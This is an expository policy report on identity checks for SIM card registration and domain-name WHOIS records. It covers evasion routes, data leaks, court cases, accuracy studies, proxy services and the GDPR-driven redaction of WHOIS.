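Biometric verification clearly improves on a paper form, though only against some of the ways in which offenders get phone numbers.

| How an offender gets a number | Paper form at a shop | Biometric match with a state database |
|---|---|---|
| Invents a name | Often works | Fails |
| Uses a stolen identity card | Often works | Fails unless the thief also has the biometric |
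| Copies a fingerprint | Not needed | Can work; a second biometric makes it harder |
| Pays or tricks a stand-in registrant | Works | Works |
| Uses a foreign SIM on roaming | Works | Works |
| Calls through an internet app | Works | Works unless the app is tied to a verified SIM |

Registration rules are hard to extend to foreign SIMs because visitors need phones. Nigeria's identity law exempts people staying less than two years from getting a National Identification Number (NIN), yet they need one to buy a SIM. The accounting firm PwC suggested that they might have to roam on their home lines. A kidnapper could also avoid the NIN requirement by roaming on a SIM from a neighbouring country.

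Internet calling is an even easier way to avoid the identity check. A journalist who refused to link her SIM told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that she now used WhatsApp for calls. India has tried to prevent this by requiring messaging services to bind each account to the SIM for its number. WhatsApp, Telegram and Snapchat had two months to comply, according to Commsrisk, a trade news site. The requirement extends a phone rule to companies that don't sell phone service, and it still doesn't protect Indians from callers whose accounts use foreign numbers.

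Stand-ins are probably the hardest to prevent, because many people knowingly sell the use of their identity, and a fingerprint scanner cannot detect such an arrangement. Pakistan's junior interior minister told the committee about a "rent-a-bank-account" trade in which account holders accept an agreed sum despite knowing that they risk prison.

### The rules of 2025 and 2026

Governments have nevertheless kept adding checks. Indonesia has required a face check for new SIMs since 1 July 2026, according to CNN Indonesia's *Registrasi nomor HP baru wajib verifikasi wajah mulai pekan depan* (2026). Customers previously registered with the numbers on their identity card and family card, but hackers had leaked so many of these numbers that they had become poor evidence of identity. South Korea has also moved to face checks for new SIMs, Commsrisk reports.

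Egypt's regulator acted in August 2026 after people complained that strangers had registered lines in their names. Customers will be able to verify themselves through their operator's app (Egypt Independent, *Egypt to introduce biometric verification to address misuse of SIM cards*, 2026). Operators must also text existing customers and tell the actual user of each line to sign a new contract at a branch. Anyone who misses the deadline loses the line permanently. Papua New Guinea's rules, which were nearing completion in October, allow a 12-month transition to SIMs linked to its digital ID (Macdonald, *PNG finalizes rules linking SIM cards to SevisPass digital ID*, 2026).

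In 2017 India's telecoms department ordered operators to check customers' biometrics against Aadhaar, the national identity database. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that operators could not make this a condition of getting a SIM. In September 2025 the department published draft rules that included a shared biometric database of telecom users, but it dropped the database from the final rules in August 2026, as Hindustan Times' *Government scraps plan for shared biometric database of telecom users* (2026) reports. Operators must still confirm who a customer is before they issue a SIM, change the customer's details or disconnect the number. A shared database could have revealed the same face registered under different names at different operators, which separate checks may miss. It would also have been an attractive target for hackers.

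Mexico has brought registration back twice since repealing its first register in 2012. In April 2021 Congress created a new register that would have included biometric data. The Supreme Court struck it down a year later, before it began operating, as a disproportionate intrusion on privacy. The current version began in January 2026, too recently to tell whether it has affected extortion.

### Equipment, lost customers and people without documents

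Pakistan's 2015 SIM registration drive cost operators more than $60 million, according to ProPakistani. That is nearly 60 cents for each of the 103 million SIMs. In Tanzania, competing operators formed a consortium and bought 25,000 registration devices to share.

Lost customers may have cost the industry more. Pakistan's mobile user base fell from 135.8 million in December 2014 to 115.4 million in June 2015, and one operator, Mobilink, lost 12% of its subscribers, according to TelecomTalk's *Pakistan had 115.4 million unverified SIM cards*. Certainly fewer than 20.4 million people lost phone service, since many Pakistanis held several cards. In Myanmar, Telenor deactivated 6.3 million SIMs in 2020, when the pandemic made phones especially necessary.

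Registration also had benefits, because a verified SIM can serve as proof of identity for a basic financial account. The number of mobile wallets in Pakistan rose from 5 million to 15 million in 2015. Customers opened about half of the new ones through biometric verification, according to *Unlocking Financial Inclusion Using Biometrically Verified SIMs*, a post from CGAP, a research partnership on access to finance. This benefit is better documented than any reduction in crime, although a voluntary check could have delivered much of it.

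SIM registration is hardest on people without documents. Privacy International estimates that roughly a billion people lack a valid government ID, and its briefing *Africa* says that women are more likely than men to lack one. Governments can also exclude a group on purpose, as Bangladesh did in 2017 when it banned operators from selling SIMs to Rohingya refugees, citing security. Biometric checks create difficulties for people who have papers but whose fingerprints a scanner cannot read. Pakistani operators issued 70,871 SIMs to such customers between January 2025 and July 2026 on the basis of a NADRA letter or a medical certificate, according to ProPakistani's *PTA Plans Facial Verification for SIM Issuance in Pakistan* (2026).

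Many people without ID ask a relative or friend to register for them, so most registrations in another person's name are probably harmless. In 2014, the Central African Republic formally allowed people without ID to register alongside somebody who had it. *User Experiences with Third-Party SIM Cards and ID Registration* (2023), an interview study in Kenya and Tanzania, found overwhelming support for registration, even among people using a SIM in another person's name. They thought it helped to track down fraudsters. But six participants, five of them Tanzanian, worried that the rules could push people into borrowing identities and so put both parties at greater risk. One of the six had lost his ID and could not get a SIM with a photocopy.

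In 2020 Tanzanian prosecutors charged the comedian Idris Sultan with failing to register a SIM previously owned by somebody else, after he posted a video of himself laughing at an old photograph of the president. People break a rule against borrowed SIMs so often that the authorities can enforce it selectively against critics.

### Leaks and surveillance

On 31 August 2022 a hacker using the name Bjorka advertised 1.3 billion Indonesian SIM registration records on an online forum. The records included national identity numbers, phone numbers and operator names. Indonesia has fewer than 300 million people, so the collection evidently contained several records for many of them. A buyer could look up the identity number behind a phone number, or assemble details convincing enough to deceive a bank.

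Insiders can leak data too. The PTA's chairman acknowledged that some mobile company employees had been involved in leaking users' data. In October 2026 police arrested a bank manager in Pakistan for allegedly selling thousands of people's NADRA records to online fraudsters, according to Daily Pakistan's *Soneri Bank Manager lands behind bars for selling Pakistanis’ NADRA Data* (2026). As more businesses check identities against a state database, more employees can see its records and could sell them.

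Government access is a separate danger because it is usually lawful. The Institute of Development Studies' *Why millions of Africans are right to resist mobile SIM card registration* notes that Nigeria's president reportedly gave security agencies access to the NIN database in February 2022, while the linking campaign was under way. In Myanmar, the danger grew after customers had registered. Telenor agreed to sell its business there in July 2021, months after a military coup, and campaigners feared that the buyer would pass subscribers' identities, call records and locations to the junta. Only half of the countries with mandatory registration had a privacy or data protection framework, according to GSMA's *Access to Mobile Services* (2018).

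### Breyer v. Germany

Germany does have such protections, and they were largely why it won the leading European case, *Breyer v. Germany*. Patrick and Jonas Breyer, two users of prepaid phones, argued that compulsory registration violated their right to private life. The European Court of Human Rights rejected their complaint by six votes to one on 30 January 2020.

The court accepted that storing their details interfered with their privacy but considered the interference fairly limited. The rule required German operators to record a customer's number, name, address, date of birth and contract date, but nothing about calls. Operators deleted the details at the end of the year after the contract ended. An authority that wanted the data needed its own legal basis for the request, and independent data protection officials could review what it did. European countries also disagreed about registration,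 so the judges gave Germany some freedom to choose.

The court said that registration greatly simplifies and speeds up investigations. The applicants replied that criminals could easily use false names or foreign SIMs, but the judges did not think the possibility of evasion made the law useless. This is reasonable, since people can evade most laws. But the court relied on a plausible account of how detectives work rather than figures for cases solved, so the judgment doesn't settle whether registration is effective.

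The dissenting judge, Carlo Ranzoni, thought his colleagues had underestimated the interference. The rule covered everybody with a phone, whether or not they were suspected of anything, and a name attached to a number can be used to find much other information. He also found the safeguards too weak, because many authorities could obtain the data without a court order and the people concerned would not necessarily find out.

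The ruling permits European countries to require registration but does not oblige them to, and the Romanian court decided against registration nineteen days later. *Breyer* dealt only with names, addresses and dates. A register of fingerprints or faces would be a much more serious interference, and a government defending one could not simply rely on the view in *Breyer* that the German rule was a limited measure.

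## Public records of domain owners, 1982 to 2017

Domain registrars published their registers of owners, whereas mobile operators disclosed their SIM registers only to the authorities, barring leaks. Until European privacy law restricted access in 2018, anyone could enter a domain name into WHOIS, the public look-up service for registration data, and read the name and address its owner had given, though these were not necessarily true.

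### A directory for a small network

*NICNAME/WHOIS* (Harrenstien and White, 1982) described a directory for users of the ARPANET, the US defence network from which the internet developed. A user sent a name to a computer at the research institute SRI International and received that person's full name, US mailing address, telephone number and network mailbox. According to BTW Media's *Before WHOIS became evidence*, the Defense Communications Agency asked people to register if they had their own user directory on an ARPANET computer and could send traffic across the network from it.

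Operators used WHOIS to find whoever was responsible for a computer when something went wrong, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Prevalence of False Contact Information for Registered Domain Names* (2005). Harrenstien, Stahl and Feinler's revised *NICNAME/WHOIS* (1985) included a sample search that returned the office address and phone number of a woman at SRI. Publishing such details carried little risk while the network's users were researchers who "largely knew and trusted each other", in the words of ICANN's *Who's Behind That Domain Name?* (2025).

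By February 2005, customers held 44.9 million names under .com, .net and .org. Police, trademark owners and people tracing spam had begun to use WHOIS. It now also listed individuals with personal websites, who still had to publish the kind of details that network technicians had once exchanged.

### Accuracy by contract

ICANN is a private non-profit corporation and cannot pass laws, so it required accurate records through a chain of contracts. In November 1998 the US Department of Commerce signed an agreement with ICANN to move the domain name system into private management. In 1999 ICANN drew up a Registrar Accreditation Agreement, which companies had to sign to register names under generic endings. Each registrar promised to run a free public WHOIS service and to make its customers promise to give accurate details. A customer who deliberately gave false details, or ignored a registrar's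 questions about their details for more than 15 days, could lose the name.

Contracts allowed ICANN to set rules for registrars in many countries without waiting for each government to pass a law, and it had accredited about 400 companies by May 2005. But the contracts did not cover country endings such as .cn or .de. They also relied on registrars to discipline their own paying customers, and registrars had to investigate a false record only when somebody reported it.

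The Department of Commerce amended its agreement with ICANN in 2003 to demand more accurate records of domain owners. GAO found that the department judged ICANN partly by the number of milestones it met. ICANN met the accuracy milestones by running a complaints system and publishing annual reports about it, neither of which showed that the records had improved.

### How many records were accurate

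The GAO drew random samples of 300 domain names each from .com, .net and .org and looked for "patently false" details, meaning details that looked obviously and intentionally false without any checking. Examples included the phone number (999) 999-9999 and the street address "asdasdasd". The GAO estimated that 5.1% of domain names had at least one patently false entry, and that 8.7% had an entry that was patently false or incomplete. The true share of false records was certainly higher, because an invented but plausible address passed this test.

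The GAO then reported the 45 patently false records in its samples to ICANN. After 30 days, 33 remained uncorrected. Eleven holders had supplied plausible details, and one domain name that was already due for deletion had been removed. Since even a government auditor's complaints usually led to no correction, few registrants can have felt much pressure to tell the truth.

NORC's *Study of the Accuracy of WHOIS Registrant Contact Information* (2010), which ICANN commissioned from a research centre at the University of Chicago, used a much more demanding method. For each of 1,419 domain names from 16 countries, staff checked whether the postal address could receive mail, searched phone books and other independent sources for a link between the registrant's name and the address, and tried to telephone the registrant, who had to acknowledge the domain and confirm the details.

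| What counted as accurate | Study | Share of names |
|---|---|---|
| No required detail missing or obviously false | GAO | 88.4% |
| Address can receive mail, allowing for small errors | NORC | 86.7% |
| All three tests, applied leniently | NORC | 46.5% |
| All three tests, applied strictly | NORC | 22.8% |

The lowest figure exaggerates the problem. Another 24.6% of names had a deliverable address and a registrant whom NORC could link to it or locate, but interviewers never got an answer from that person. A name could therefore have failed the strict test only because its registrant didn't pick up the phone. NORC thought registrants with something to hide were most likely to be among the 29% of names with more serious failures, such as an undeliverable address or a registrant whom nobody could find.

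Many of the errors were innocent. Over 20% of the registrants interviewed had never heard of WHOIS. One had entered the address of the person whose computer she was using, and others put "self" as the registrant because they did not understand the form. Some wanted to keep their address private. None of the people NORC reached denied owning the domain in their name, so it found no stolen identities. But it pointed out that offenders hardly needed to steal one, because registrars asked for no proof of identity and a customer could make up a name.

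NORC suggested that registrars could at least match the registrant's name and address to the payment card, though it admitted that a thief with a stolen card would pass this check. It also warned that stricter checks would raise the price of domains for everyone, and that registrars would have to introduce them together. A registrar acting alone would presumably lose customers to cheaper rivals with looser checks.

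### China asks for papers

A month before NORC delivered its report, CNNIC, the registry for China's .cn ending, began to require proof of identity, which ICANN's registrars did not. For much of 2007 and 2008, CNNIC had sold names for one yuan (10 to 15 US cents) and required few documents, so spammers bought them in bulk. According to Spamhaus (2009), an organisation that tracks spam, .cn got such a bad reputation that many networks outside China blocked mail containing .cn links.

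CNNIC announced new rules on 11 December 2009 and enforced them from 14 December. Applicants had to submit paperwork such as company credentials and a stamped seal. The rules also limited registrations by individuals and by customers of foreign registrars. The lowest registration price rose to 69 yuan, about $10.

Liu, Levchenko and colleagues (2011), in *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention*, measured how spammers reacted. They collected domain names from spam sent to trap email accounts between mid-November 2009 and mid-March 2010, and looked up the registration dates of a random 1,000. New .cn names in this sample nearly vanished within days of the announcement. Spammers had rarely used Russia's .ru ending before, but they bought a burst of .ru names immediately afterwards, and from mid-January they registered about as many as they once had under .cn. Their purchases under .com,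 .net and .org stayed steady, so the drop in .cn names does not seem to reflect a general decline in spam.

Spammers kept linking to .cn names for another six weeks, evidently using up a stockpile, and then switched to .ru within one week in late January. The total volume of spam stayed the same.

The stockpile lasted even though CNNIC's rules also applied to existing names. According to a blog post by Internet Domain Registry (2009), CNNIC ordered that any name reported for false details be cancelled within five days. Either few people reported the spammers' names or registrars were slow to cancel them.

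This is the closest thing to an experiment in the early history of domain checks, because one large ending changed its rules abruptly while others did not. It is also better evidence than anything on SIM registration from the same years. But it can't show how much the identity papers mattered, because the minimum price rose almost seventyfold at the same time. Liu and colleagues emphasise cost, noting that spammers moved to the next cheapest ending. Much of the fall in .cn registrations also came before the announcement, and they suggest this was because some spammers had inside knowledge. Part of the fall may instead have been unrelated to the new rules, since spammers buy in bursts and had registered unusually many .cn names in late November.

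CNNIC could reasonably call the result a success, since it wanted spammers off .cn, but people who received spam gained nothing. Liu and colleagues conclude that raising the price of domains everywhere would probably hold spammers back, though honest buyers would also pay more. An increase by one registry does little while cheap domains remain available elsewhere.

The researchers compared the Chinese rules with an approach that did not depend on identity. In September 2010 the large registrar eNom agreed to let LegitScript, a company that vets online pharmacies, help it find illegal ones among its customers. By late January 2011, eNom had suspended 825 (67%) of its 1,223 pharmacy domains that had appeared in spam. Suspension disables a name that the spammer has already paid for, whereas CNNIC's rules let spammers keep using names they had already registered. But the effect of suspension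 was also limited, because spammers could use other registrars. One pharmacy sales network moved 100 of its names to another registrar in three days, and eNom had sold only 9% of the 14,286 pharmacy names that the researchers identified.

### What registrars had to check from 2013

ICANN chose a much milder remedy than CNNIC. ICANN's *2013 Registrar Accreditation Agreement* gave registrars 15 days after a sale, a transfer from another registrar or a change of registrant to complete the following steps:

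1. Check that the customer has filled in every required field.
2. Check that the email address, phone number and postal address are in a proper format.
3. Check that the parts of the postal address fit together, for instance that the street exists in the city, where this is technically and commercially feasible.
4. Send a code to the registrant's email address or phone number and wait for the registrant to return it. Either one is enough.
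5. If no reply comes, verify the contact details manually or suspend the domain until somebody has done so.

A registrar also had to repeat the email check if it learned that the details might be wrong, for example because a message bounced. If someone other than the registrant was paying for the domain and did not reply, the registrar had to check that person's details manually but could leave the domain working.

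These steps test whether a contact can be reached, but they don't establish who the person is. Suppose a fraudster copies a stranger's name and address from a phone book and adds a newly created email account. The address is in the right format, the street exists in the city, and the fraudster returns the code sent to the new mailbox. The registrar has done everything the agreement requires, yet the public record names the stranger. The checks should catch careless errors such as a mistyped email address, so they probably did more to correct honest customers' records than to expose dishonest customers.

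Two other details weakened the checks further. A registrar did not have to repeat them for contact details it had already verified, unless it had reason to doubt them, so a single mailbox could serve for hundreds of domains. The June 2012 draft of ICANN's *Whois Accuracy Program Specification* (2013) would have required registrars to finish the checks before a new name started working, but the April 2013 version allowed them 15 days after registration. Liu and colleagues cite research on one spam network whose domains stayed in use for less than six days on average, well within that limit.

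ICANN also wanted to measure accuracy regularly through an Accuracy Reporting System. NORC carried out a pilot, and ICANN published it for comment to help settle the system's methods, according to Domain Mondo's *ICANN WHOIS Accuracy Pilot Study Report* (2015).

### Privacy and proxy services

Customers who did not want their home address published online could use a privacy or proxy service. Registrars introduced these services in the late 1990s and early 2000s, according to *Privacy/Proxy Services*, a study by the DNS Research Federation. A privacy service leaves the registrant's name in the public record but replaces the contact details with its own. A proxy service registers the domain in its own name and lets the customer use it, so the customer does not appear in the record.

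NORC found its highest proportion of accurate records among domains that used privacy and proxy services, because a proxy company has no reason to hide its own address. A record could therefore be accurate without helping anyone find the person using the domain. The 2013 agreement partly addressed this by requiring registrars to keep the contact details of customers who used the registrars' own privacy and proxy services. A proxy that received reasonable evidence of harm also had to identify its customer to the complainant within seven days or accept liability.

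Critics suspected that privacy and proxy services mainly sheltered criminals. Clayton and Mansfield tested this for ICANN in *A Study of Whois Privacy and Proxy Service Abuse*, using more than 70,000 domains under five generic endings, grouped by what their owners did with them. Callers phoned a sample of the registrants whose records gave a plausible number, spoke to them in their own language, and asked whether they had registered the domain. Clayton and Mansfield counted a registrant as unreachable if the domain used a privacy or proxy service, the record had no valid number, the call did not connect, or the person who answered denied knowing of the domain.

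| Type of site | Used a privacy or proxy service | Impossible to reach by phone |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing on specially registered domains | 31.2% | 92.5% |
| Advance-fee fraud and similar scams | 46.5% | 88.9% |
| Unlicensed pharmacies | 54.8% | 91.8% |
| Licensed pharmacies | 8.8% | 24.2% |
| Banks | 28.2% | 44.6% |
| Adult websites | 44.2% | 55.1% |

The second column includes everyone in the first, which makes lawful users of privacy services look evasive. Leaving out domains that use these services gives a clearer comparison. Among registrants who published their own contact details, roughly 80 to 90% in the three criminal groups could not be reached using those details, compared with about 17 to 23% in the three lawful groups.

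Clayton and Mansfield therefore expected that abolishing these services would achieve little. Criminals would switch to false details, as many others already had, while banks and adult sites would lose a legitimate protection. ICANN's Business Constituency, which represents commercial internet users, read the same study as evidence of widespread abuse and said that an overhaul of WHOIS was "not only warranted, but necessary". The figures support Clayton and Mansfield on abolition, but the study did not test identity verification, so it doesn't rule out an overhaul that includes it.

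The high rates among criminals also don't mean that the typical customer of a privacy service is a criminal. If 10 in every 1,000 domains were malicious, and half of these used a privacy or proxy service along with 20% of the other 990, the services would cover 203 domains. Only five of those, or about 2.5%, would be malicious.

Criminals paid for proxies, even though false details were free, partly because campaigners used the accuracy rules against unlicensed pharmacies by complaining that their WHOIS details were false. That complaint fails against a proxy, whose details are true. CircleID's *Proxy Privacy User Higher for Illicit Domains* (2011) reports research by the campaign group KnujOn, which found privacy or proxy services on 39% of 27,414 illicit pharmacy domains. In a separate study, KnujOn found more than 100 such domains where removing the privacy service revealed false details.

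Honest registrants also had reason to hide their contact details, because spammers and other nuisance callers could collect them from WHOIS as easily as investigators could. Another study for ICANN estimated that 44% of registrants would experience some misuse of their details, but Clayton and Mansfield consider the figure speculative because few people answered the study's surveys.

### What investigators did with false details

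False records hindered efforts to stop fraud less than one might expect, because investigators usually ask the hosting company or the registrar to remove a fraudulent page, and neither needs WHOIS to contact its own customer. An obviously false record could even help by strengthening the argument that somebody had registered the domain for a bad purpose.

False details also helped investigators link an offender's domains. Clayton and Mansfield explain that it is quite hard to invent many sets of details without leaving a pattern. For example, a fraudster might register 200 domains under different names but give the same made-up phone number each time. When a bank complains about one of them, an investigator can search for the number, find the other 199 and ask for their suspension before anyone has used them. If an older domain with the same number carries the fraudster's real name, the investigator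 also has a suspect. This happens occasionally, because some criminals use their own names at first and become careful only later.

Domains often shared contact details. In a week of domains from a spam blocklist, Clayton and Mansfield found 19 phone numbers that were each used for more than 100 domains, including one used for 947. They suspect that people who register misspellings of famous web addresses care less about staying anonymous than about keeping their domains from being linked to each other. A company that finds that one person registered hundreds of misspellings of its name can deal with them all in a single action.

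A proxy service interferes with this method because thousands of unrelated customers share its address and phone number. Linking also requires access to the records of domains that nobody has reported, since the investigator in the example starts with one reported domain and has to search for the other 199. Security companies and researchers could search these records without a court order only while registrars published their customers' details.

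## How European privacy law closed the public WHOIS, 2018 to 2026

In 2003 the Article 29 Working Party, which brought together European data protection authorities, objected to the public WHOIS. It accepted that a registrar should know who its customers were but saw no legal ground for forcing private individuals to publish their details. It repeated the objection in December 2017. ICANN kept requiring registrars to publish the details until the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), with fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, made doing so too risky.

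### Why compulsory publication was unlawful

The GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018, two years after its adoption. *From WHOIS to WHOWAS*, by Lu, Liu and colleagues, explains that the law protects any information about an identifiable person, including names and email addresses, and that disclosing such information counts as processing it. A company needs a legal basis to process personal data, and one was hard to establish for WHOIS.

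Customers had to agree to publication to buy a generic domain name, so their consent was hardly free. The law also lets a company use data only for the purpose it collected them for, and only as much as that purpose requires (data minimisation). A registrar needs an address to bill a customer or to contact them when something goes wrong, but it can do both without publishing the address. WHOIS also gave the same full record to somebody tracing a hacked computer and to somebody compiling a mailing list.

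There is little good evidence on how many people were harmed by the publication of WHOIS records, but investigators' methods show the danger. *ICANN GDPR and WHOIS Users Survey* (Piscitello, 2018) describes taking an email address from a public social media page and searching for domains registered with it. A stalker could run the same search and find the registrant's street address.

### One week's notice

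ICANN adopted its Temporary Specification on 17 May 2018, a week before the law took effect. Registrars still had to collect the same data as before, but registrars and registries had to redact part of the public record if they were based in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), served customers there or used a data processor there. They replaced the registrant's name, street, city, postal code and phone number with a phrase such as "redacted for privacy", or left them blank, unless the customer agreed to publication. The registrant's organisation, province and country stayed public, as did technical details such as the date of registration.

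Registrars also had to provide a web form or an anonymised email address through which strangers could write to the registrant. Lu and colleagues registered domains at 20 registrars and sent themselves messages this way. The messages arrived, but a registrant who replied revealed their real email address.

The specification left two choices to registrars and registries. They could redact customers outside Europe as well, and they could treat companies like individuals.

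### EPAG refuses to collect

ICANN wanted the record behind the public WHOIS page to stay complete, with an administrative and a technical contact as well as the registrant. BDK Advokati's *German court rules against ICANN on data protection grounds* explains that the administrative contact could sign applications for the domain and receive messages about it, while the technical contact handled technical matters. On 25 May, EPAG, a registrar in Bonn owned by the Canadian company Tucows, stopped collecting data on both contacts, saying that the GDPR did not allow it. ICANN asked the Regional Court in Bonn for an injunction to make EPAG continue.

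The court refused within days. It found that ICANN had not shown that it needed the other two contacts, because customers had always been free to enter their own details for all three roles. The court said the registrant's details should be enough to deal with crime, infringement and security problems, according to OnlineDomain's *German appellate court denies ICANN injunction* (2018). Reports disagree about whether the court also found that collecting the other contacts would violate data minimisation. Silicon Republic's *ICANN incurs the wrath of EU data regulators under GDPR rules* says it did, whereas Techdirt's *ICANN Loses Yet Again In Its Quixotic Quest* says it left that question open.

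ICANN appealed to the Higher Regional Court in Cologne. EPAG was changing its systems so that customers could no longer enter the extra contacts, and ICANN argued that the data would be "irretrievably lost", according to Pinsent Masons' *ICANN loses injunction bid in dispute over WHOIS data in Germany*. The Cologne court refused the injunction, then refused again in September, saying that a contract dispute should not be settled in preliminary proceedings (ICANN, 2018).

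The case concerned contacts that often duplicated the registrant's details, so the immediate loss was probably small. But Murphy (2018) noted in *Court denies ICANN’s GDPR injunction against Tucows* that the ruling might also let registrars delete contacts they already held. Deleting a name, or never collecting it, would matter more than hiding it from the public, because a registrar can still give police a hidden name.

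### How much disappeared

Lu and colleagues measured the closure using 1.2 billion WHOIS records for 267 million domains, which a security company had gathered in 2018 and 2019. They looked for repeated text, because registrars marked redacted records with many different phrases in several languages. A registrar that redacts automatically fills thousands of records with nearly identical text, whereas real customers have different names and addresses. The researchers' software grouped similar records from each company, week by week, and counted those that fitted no group. At the registrar GoDaddy, the share of European records that fitted no group fell from 90% at the start of January 2018 to 0.2% in early August.

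Of 143 registrars and registries with many European customers, 124 (86.7%) had hidden nearly all of those customers' details for most of 2019. Of these, 100 were ready by 25 May 2018, though only two registrars had begun redacting on a large scale before ICANN published its specification. Some of the exceptions were deliberate. The .us registry continued to publish registrants' details, which the US government had decided in 2005 should not be private. The registrars NameCheap and NameSilo told the researchers that their visible customers had chosen to be listed.

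Most companies also redacted the records of customers outside Europe. Only 88 of the 124 companies had enough non-European records for Lu and colleagues to test, and 80 of those 88 (91%) redacted them. The paper reports the share as 64.5% because it divides by all 124. One large registrar told the researchers that treating all customers alike was easier than working out in a week whom the law covered. It also expected other places to pass similar laws, as California had.

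Interisle's *WHOIS Contact Data Availability and Registrant Classification Study* (2021) found that registrars and registries had redacted the contact details of 57% of generic top-level domain names. When names behind proxy services were included, WHOIS did not identify 86.5% of registrants, up from 24% before the change. Interisle also visited 3,000 domains to see whether the website named its owner. It estimated that neither WHOIS nor the website identified the holders of 51.7% of names, up from about 18%.

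The 24% figure makes the old system look better than it was. NORC's 2010 study suggests that many of the names that disappeared from public WHOIS in 2018 would not have led anyone to the domain's owner, although even false details had helped people link domains to one another.

### Five times more than the law required

Interisle says ICANN's policy let registrars and registries hide "perhaps five times as much" data as the GDPR required. The GDPR protects people rather than companies, and it generally does not cover an American who buys a name from an American registrar.

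Lu and colleagues' data allow a rough check of Interisle's figure. About 12% of the domains in their collection had a registrant in the European Economic Area, but registrars and registries redacted 57%. If the law required redaction for all of the 12% and for nobody else, they redacted nearly five times as many as they had to. Some of the 12% belonged to companies, which would make the excess larger, although a company's record may contain an employee's name, which is personal data. The excess would be smaller if we count everyone the GDPR protects, because it also binds businesses established in the EU whatever their customers' nationality. A German registrar, for example, has to protect its American customers too. Interisle's figure is therefore a fair estimate of the scale, but a rough one, as its "perhaps" suggests.

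The excess is not surprising, because a registrar may be fined for publishing a private person's address but loses nothing by hiding a company's. Asking customers whether they are individuals or companies would help, but some would answer incorrectly, as people did on the old WHOIS forms.

ICANN's governmental advisers asked again in May 2026 for registrars to publish companies' details. Domain Brief's *Bei der Unterscheidung juristischer Personen bleibt vorerst alles beim Alten* reports that the chair of ICANN's board replied in August that its policy would not change. ICANN will give registrars guidance and data fields for marking a customer as a company, but will not require them to make the distinction. Germany's .de registry has published companies' details since December 2025, under the newer European rules on domain data.

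### What investigators said they had lost

Two industry groups that fight phishing and spam, APWG and M3AAWG, surveyed investigators about four months after the change. The survey, led by Piscitello, received 327 responses. Some 85% of respondents used WHOIS to identify attackers or victims, and 84% used it to link domains to an attack. Because of redaction, 49% used it less and another 13% had given it up. One respondent had abandoned research on domains that imitate a company's address to send its staff fake invoices and instructions. Registrants of these domains tended to fill in their details in a consistent way, so finding one domain had led the researcher to others and made it possible to warn the targets.

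Some networks had blocked entire domain endings because, after redaction, they could no longer tell which names belonged together. The blocks also affected the mail and websites of honest registrants who used the same endings as criminals.

The groups repeated the survey three years later. *ICANN, GDPR, and the WHOIS* (Weissinger, Piscitello and Wilson, 2021) reports that 94% of the 277 respondents found it harder to investigate how domains and offenders were related. Two-thirds said they had become worse at detecting malicious domains, and only 2% thought the Temporary Specification was working.

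These percentages need some discounting. The organisers recruited through mailing lists that reached an estimated 2,500 to 5,000 investigators in 2018, so between 7 and 13% of them replied, and people whose work had suffered had the most reason to reply. Piscitello calculated a margin of error of about five percentage points, but the formula assumes a random sample. The surveys can't establish a trend, because the share of lawyers and intellectual property specialists rose by 16 points between them. Piscitello also worked at Interisle, so the surveys and the 2021 measurement are not independent.

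Even so, respondents were describing their own jobs, and other evidence suggests they did so accurately. Lu and colleagues found 51 papers from leading security and measurement conferences since 2005 that relied on WHOIS. Of these, 35 used details that registrars now hide, for example to group scam domains by owner. The other 16 used only fields that remain public, such as the registration date.

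### Phishing and spam after May 2018

The surveys cannot show whether the public suffered more crime, but early counts of phishing and spam show no increase. APWG, which helped run the surveys, counted about 264,000 phishing sites in the first quarter of 2018, 233,000 in the second and 138,000 in the fourth. The security company Recorded Future reported in August 2018 that spam made up about 85% of email, about the same as in May.

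The phishing count can't show that redaction did no harm, because losing WHOIS could itself have lowered the count. APWG also worried that phishers were getting better at hiding their sites. Suppose criminals set up 1,000 phishing sites a month and investigators find 800 of them, including 200 through shared contact details. If that method stops working and nothing replaces it, the count falls to 600 while the number of sites stays the same.

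APWG's count of phishing sites returned to about 266,000 in the third quarter of 2019, then dropped again. A rise would have been as hard to interpret as a fall, because phishing also depends on the price of domains, the ease of breaking into other people's websites and many other things that changed during those months.

How long attacks stay online would be a better measure, because investigators say that redaction hurts victims through delay. In the 2021 survey, over 70% said that responding to threats now took unacceptably long, but the survey collected opinions and did not measure response times. The delay may also fall mostly on sites that nobody has reported yet. Removing a known phishing site should take about as long as before, since hosts and registrars don't need WHOIS to find their own customers. But investigators can no longer use that site's registration details to find, say,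 50 other domains the same person has bought. The average removal time for reported sites could stay the same while those 50 remained online for days longer.

Redaction was not universal, so researchers could still test whether it protects criminals. The .us registry continued to publish registrants' details, and eight registrars in Lu and colleagues' study hid only those of Europeans. If redaction does protect criminals, investigators' searches for related domains should have slowed more elsewhere than under .us. The eight registrars would make a poorer comparison group, because an offender using one of them could have their details hidden by claiming to live in Europe.

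### The central system that ICANN priced and shelved

The Temporary Specification called for registrars to disclose hidden details to people with a legitimate purpose, such as police and lawyers, but did not specify precisely how. In the 2018 survey, most respondents said that investigators did not know how to make a request, and registrars often refused those who did.

ICANN's policymakers therefore proposed a single System for Standardized Access/Disclosure (SSAD) in 2020. Everyone who wanted to see hidden details would first have needed accreditation, a stricter identity check than the one planned for domain buyers. Registrars would have had up to ten business days to answer some requests. About 65% of the investigators in the 2021 survey said they needed an answer within one day when dealing with malware or phishing.

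The plan did not go ahead in that form because it was too expensive. ICANN (2022) estimated that the system, with eight kinds of participant and 60 processes, would take three to four years and $20 million to $27 million to develop, then cost between $14 million and $107 million a year to run. The range of running costs was so wide because most of the cost depended on the number of users, which nobody could predict. According to Domain Incite's *Whois reform to take four years, cost up to $107 million*, ICANN had earlier guessed about $9 million to build the system and a similar amount each year to run it.

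In November 2023 ICANN launched a much simpler system, the Registration Data Request Service. It gives requesters a standard form and forwards each request to the registrar, which decides whether to disclose the data. *$3,000 to do a Whois lookup?* (Murphy, 2025) puts the development cost at $1.65 million.

### About 970 disclosures in two years

The service ran as a pilot until 30 November 2025. In that time, users looked up more than 40,400 domains and submitted over 3,700 requests, according to ICANN (2026). Trademark and copyright interests made 32% of the requests. Law enforcement made 16%, or roughly 590 requests worldwide in two years.

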